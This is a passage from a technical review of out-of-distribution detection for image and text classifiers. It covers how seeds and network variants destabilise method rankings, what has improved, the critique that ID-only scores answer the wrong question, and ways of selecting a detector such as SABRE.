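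The last mechanism can operate even if no one makes questionable choices. Researchers first showed that most of these methods work on ImageNet with the same public ResNet-50. They try many ideas and publish the ones that raise the score. If they all test their ideas on one network, the published ones will tend to suit that network.

### Small changes to the network

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) examined how large a gain must be to be meaningful. In eight comparisons from the first OpenOOD benchmark, the best method led the second-best by 0.1 to 2.5 points of AUROC. They then trained networks that differed in details with little effect on accuracy, and ran seven scores on each. The scores were MSP, MaxLogit, energy, KNN, Mahalanobis distance and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how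 densely training features surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

One such detail is the code that adapts ResNet, which was designed for large photographs, to CIFAR's tiny images. This code varies between implementations. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 94.50%, 93.64% and 92.91%. With SVHN's house numbers as the OOD images, MaxLogit had AUROCs of 88.99%, 80.05% and 70.13%. KNN performed best on two versions and LOF on the third.

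The random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, is another detail. The table shows four of the scores on ten CIFAR-10 ResNets that differ only in their seeds. "Spread" is the highest AUROC minus the lowest, in points, and rank 1 is the best of seven.

| Score | SVHN, mean AUROC (%) | Spread | Ranks | CIFAR-100, mean AUROC (%) | Spread | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.77 | 3.28 | 1 to 3 | 85.87 | 1.34 | always 3 |
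| Energy | 84.27 | 4.77 | 2 to 6 | 87.77 | 1.29 | always 1 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 | 23.01 | 4 to 7 | 63.94 | 21.53 | 4 to 6 |
| KNN | 76.84 | 50.02 | 1 to 7 | 64.27 | 24.13 | 4 to 7 |

The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.27 points, yet KNN could be the best score or the worst depending on the seed. Szyc and colleagues conclude that one could get almost any ranking by picking the seed, which is true of some scores on SVHN but not in general. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD images, energy, MaxLogit and MSP took the first three places in the same order with all ten seeds.

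New random splits of the data into training and test images also changed which method scored best on SVHN. Drawing a different random sample of 10,000 images from the same OOD dataset moved AUROC by at most 1.5 points, so the instability comes from the network rather than the choice of test images.

The best method also depended on the metric. Over the ten seeds, MSP had the best average AUROC on SVHN, but a version of LOF had the best average FPR95 (62.27%, against 74.50% for MSP). In the experiment with three ResNet versions and two OOD datasets, Szyc and colleagues report different winners by AUROC and by FPR95 in three of the six cases.

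Their explanation is that training fixes the boundaries between classes, which determine accuracy, but leaves the overall shape of the features free to vary. Scores that model this shape, such as KNN and Mahalanobis distance, should then be less stable than scores based on logits. The ResNet results fit this prediction, but the language results don't. Across eight copies of the text model BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to sort news articles, MSP varied by 35.68 points and Mahalanobis distance by only 8.27.

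The 50-point swing is also unlikely to be typical. Across Zhang and colleagues' three CIFAR-10 networks, KNN's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.20 points or less. Those networks were more accurate, at about 95% rather than 93%, and had fewer features. But even this much variation is enough to cover a published margin of 0.1 points. Szyc and colleagues recommend training several networks and reporting confidence intervals, but admit that this takes a lot of computation for large models.

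### What has improved

The gains on the standard test are still real. On the usual ImageNet ResNet-50, far-OOD AUROC rose from 85.23% with MSP to 96.53% with SCALE, a much larger difference than retraining a network normally produces. SCALE also had the best mean rank across Krumpl and colleagues' 56 training recipes. Someone who has an ordinary ResNet-50 and expects OOD images that are clearly unlike its training data has far better tools than in 2020.

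Near-OOD detection has improved more slowly, from 76.02% to 81.36% on the same network. Zhang and colleagues think this may be partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images. They also found that better training and better scores can reinforce each other. Training with AugMix, which blends each image with altered copies of itself, raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.47 points with MSP and by 3.99 points with ASH, which reached 82.16%.

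The case for progress is strongest in understanding why the scores fail. Müller and Hein traced many of the Mahalanobis score's failures to variation in feature length, and normalising the features then helped on 41 of 44 networks. Guglielmo and Masana found that scaling methods can break down when features may be negative, and designed RAS to work without requiring non-negative features. RAS may well be more useful than SCALE for someone with a different network, although it does worse on the standard ResNet-50 and so would look like a step back in a table of record results.

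The tests have improved as well. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO after finding ID objects in more than half the images of some OOD test sets. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a different error in a benchmark of scanned documents. The benchmark treated memos as OOD, but both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector contained memos. The detector correctly scored them as familiar, which gave it an AUROC of 32.6%. Removing the memos and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

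When this error is present, a linear classifier given the labels separates the "OOD" class almost perfectly, while detectors fitted only on ID data do badly. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard dataset pairs and found it only in CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which is a hard pair rather than an example of the error. The usual benchmarks therefore seem to be free of this error.

### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

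A more basic objection is that no score of this kind can solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call the use of classifiers trained only on ID data "fundamentally flawed". Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and confidence scores measure how sure the network is of the label, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

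They start from the premise that training doesn't require a classifier to learn what sets an unseen class apart. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from trucks don't separate cats from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. To estimate how much of the error comes from such overlap, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both ID and OOD features. They assume that no feature-based score can separate what the oracle can't. With a very large vision transformer, the oracle's error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images chosen to contain only new classes.

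The premise is sound, but three classes are an extreme case, since a network with 1,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions. The oracle isn't a strict limit either. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, the OOD points lay on both sides of the ID classes, so a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while relative Mahalanobis distance reached 100%. A score such as GRAM can also use earlier layers, which may keep information that the last features have lost.

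Li and colleagues then argue that even when the features do contain the difference, one can't know which directions matter without seeing the OOD data. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC on each OOD dataset. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped a small ViT with ImageNet-OOD worsened its detection on Textures and iNaturalist.

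This seems to me the best-supported part of the argument, and Balachandran's results are consistent with it. In 19 settings without the memo error, a linear classifier trained with labels on a set of signals reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, while detectors fitted only on ID data made much poorer use of the same signals. Some of the gap can be closed without OOD data, though. Normalising the features improved Mahalanobis distance on most networks, and it needs only ID images.

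The next premise, that networks are more confident on ID images than on OOD images, does not always hold. An ID photograph from ImageNet that shows several objects can have several correct labels, so a network should have low confidence in any one of them. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 60%. Networks can also be confident on OOD images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and MaxLogit, energy and entropy all averaged over 60%.

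Two of their examples are weaker than they look. In the first, confidence scores do no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that these images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. In the second, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the examples in the SNLI dataset. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so its examples are ID by the label-based definition, and the model was correct to accept them.

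Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies do not fix the mismatch. Adding MSP to Mahalanobis distance helped on Textures but not reliably on other datasets. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers improved detection on most datasets, but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10 points. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for things that resembled its training examples. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown class classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

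Modelling the density of the ID data does not solve the problem either, as a small example shows. Suppose ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The true ID density ranks values by their closeness to 0. Its AUROC is Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))², or about 85.5%, where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. A model with its mean moved far below 0 fits the ID data very badly, but it ranks smaller values as more ID and gets an AUROC of Φ(√2), or about 92.1%. It detects OOD values better despite its worse fit because the best ranking depends on where the OOD data lies.

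Li and colleagues' argument establishes that a score computed from ID data alone can't be guaranteed to detect every kind of OOD input. It doesn't establish that such scores are useless, because a score that measures something slightly different from whether an input is OOD can still give the right result most of the time. How often it does has to be tested, and their experiments leave out some of the strongest candidates. Their "best method" is the best of six scores (MSP, MaxLogit, energy, ViM and two forms of Mahalanobis distance), which don't include KNN, ReAct, ASH or SCALE. SCALE's far-OOD FPR95 of 16.53% on a ResNet-50 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole approach has failed, though its near-OOD figure of about 60% is much closer to what Li and colleagues would predict.

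### Choosing a detector for each case

If different scores suit different cases, adding more of them helps only when users can tell which one to use. *MetaOOD* (2024) selects a detector without labels from the new task. It records how well each detector did on past pairs of datasets, describes the datasets with a language model, and picks a detector based on which past tasks the new one resembles. *M3OOD* (2025) applies the same idea to data that combines several types of input, such as video and sound. Both methods depend on the new task being similar to a past one.

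*SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) uses labelled examples from the new setting instead. It tests nine detectors with CLIP. With ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, energy had an AUROC of 98.5% and Mahalanobis distance 93.1%. On microscope images of bowel tissue, with some tissue types held out as OOD, energy fell to 43.6% and MSP to 29.9%, both worse than guessing, while Mahalanobis distance fell less, to 79.6%.

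SABRE measures each detector's AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample that includes OOD images, and gives the detector the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets a weight of zero. For each new image, one language model chooses up to three detectors to run, and a second language model summarises the evidence so far. The final score is the weighted average of the detectors' scores. The table shows AUROC on the bowel tissue.

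| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest detector alone | 1 | 79.9 |
| All nine, weighted | 9 | 78.7 |
| Random choice, weighted | 2.3 | 76.6 |
| SABRE | 2.6 | 76.3 |
| All nine, equal weights | 9 | 68.6 |

Random choice does as well as the language model, so the benefit comes from the weights, as Wisell and Sekeh say. They describe SABRE as a way to track the best single detector rather than to beat it. SABRE still scored slightly higher than that detector at least twice, by 98.3% to 97.7% on iNaturalist and by 81.9% to 80.4% on tissue from other hospitals with a larger CLIP model.

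Whether selecting a detector beats using a fixed one depends on the fixed detector. On the main bowel-tissue dataset, SABRE is far better than energy or MSP. On the other two tissue datasets it still clearly beats MSP, but energy does about as well as SABRE, with AUROCs of 67.7% and 51.4%. The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is mixed. On the four natural-image datasets, Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 93.1% and 96.6%, while SABRE stayed within about a point of the best detector and reached 98.3% on iNaturalist. On the three tissue datasets, Mahalanobis distance had 79.6%, 70.8% and 53.5%, and SABRE had 76.3%, 64.4% and 51.4%. The two sets of figures come from different samples of images, but they give no evidence that selection was better on tissue. However, nobody could have known beforehand that Mahalanobis distance was the safe choice.

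The main comparison also leaves out the simplest selection method, which is to use whichever detector did best on the labelled sample. With 75 ID and 75 OOD images, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is precise enough to rule out MSP and energy on the bowel tissue. The remaining detectors differ so little that choosing the wrong one would lower AUROC by only a few points.

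All of this requires labelled OOD images from the place where the classifier will be used, which post-hoc scores were supposed to make unnecessary. Fifty were enough in one test, but they can only represent OOD inputs that someone has already seen. Selection also can't help when none of the detectors can recognise the OOD images. On a third tissue dataset, from stomach cancers, the best of the nine detectors reached 52.1%.
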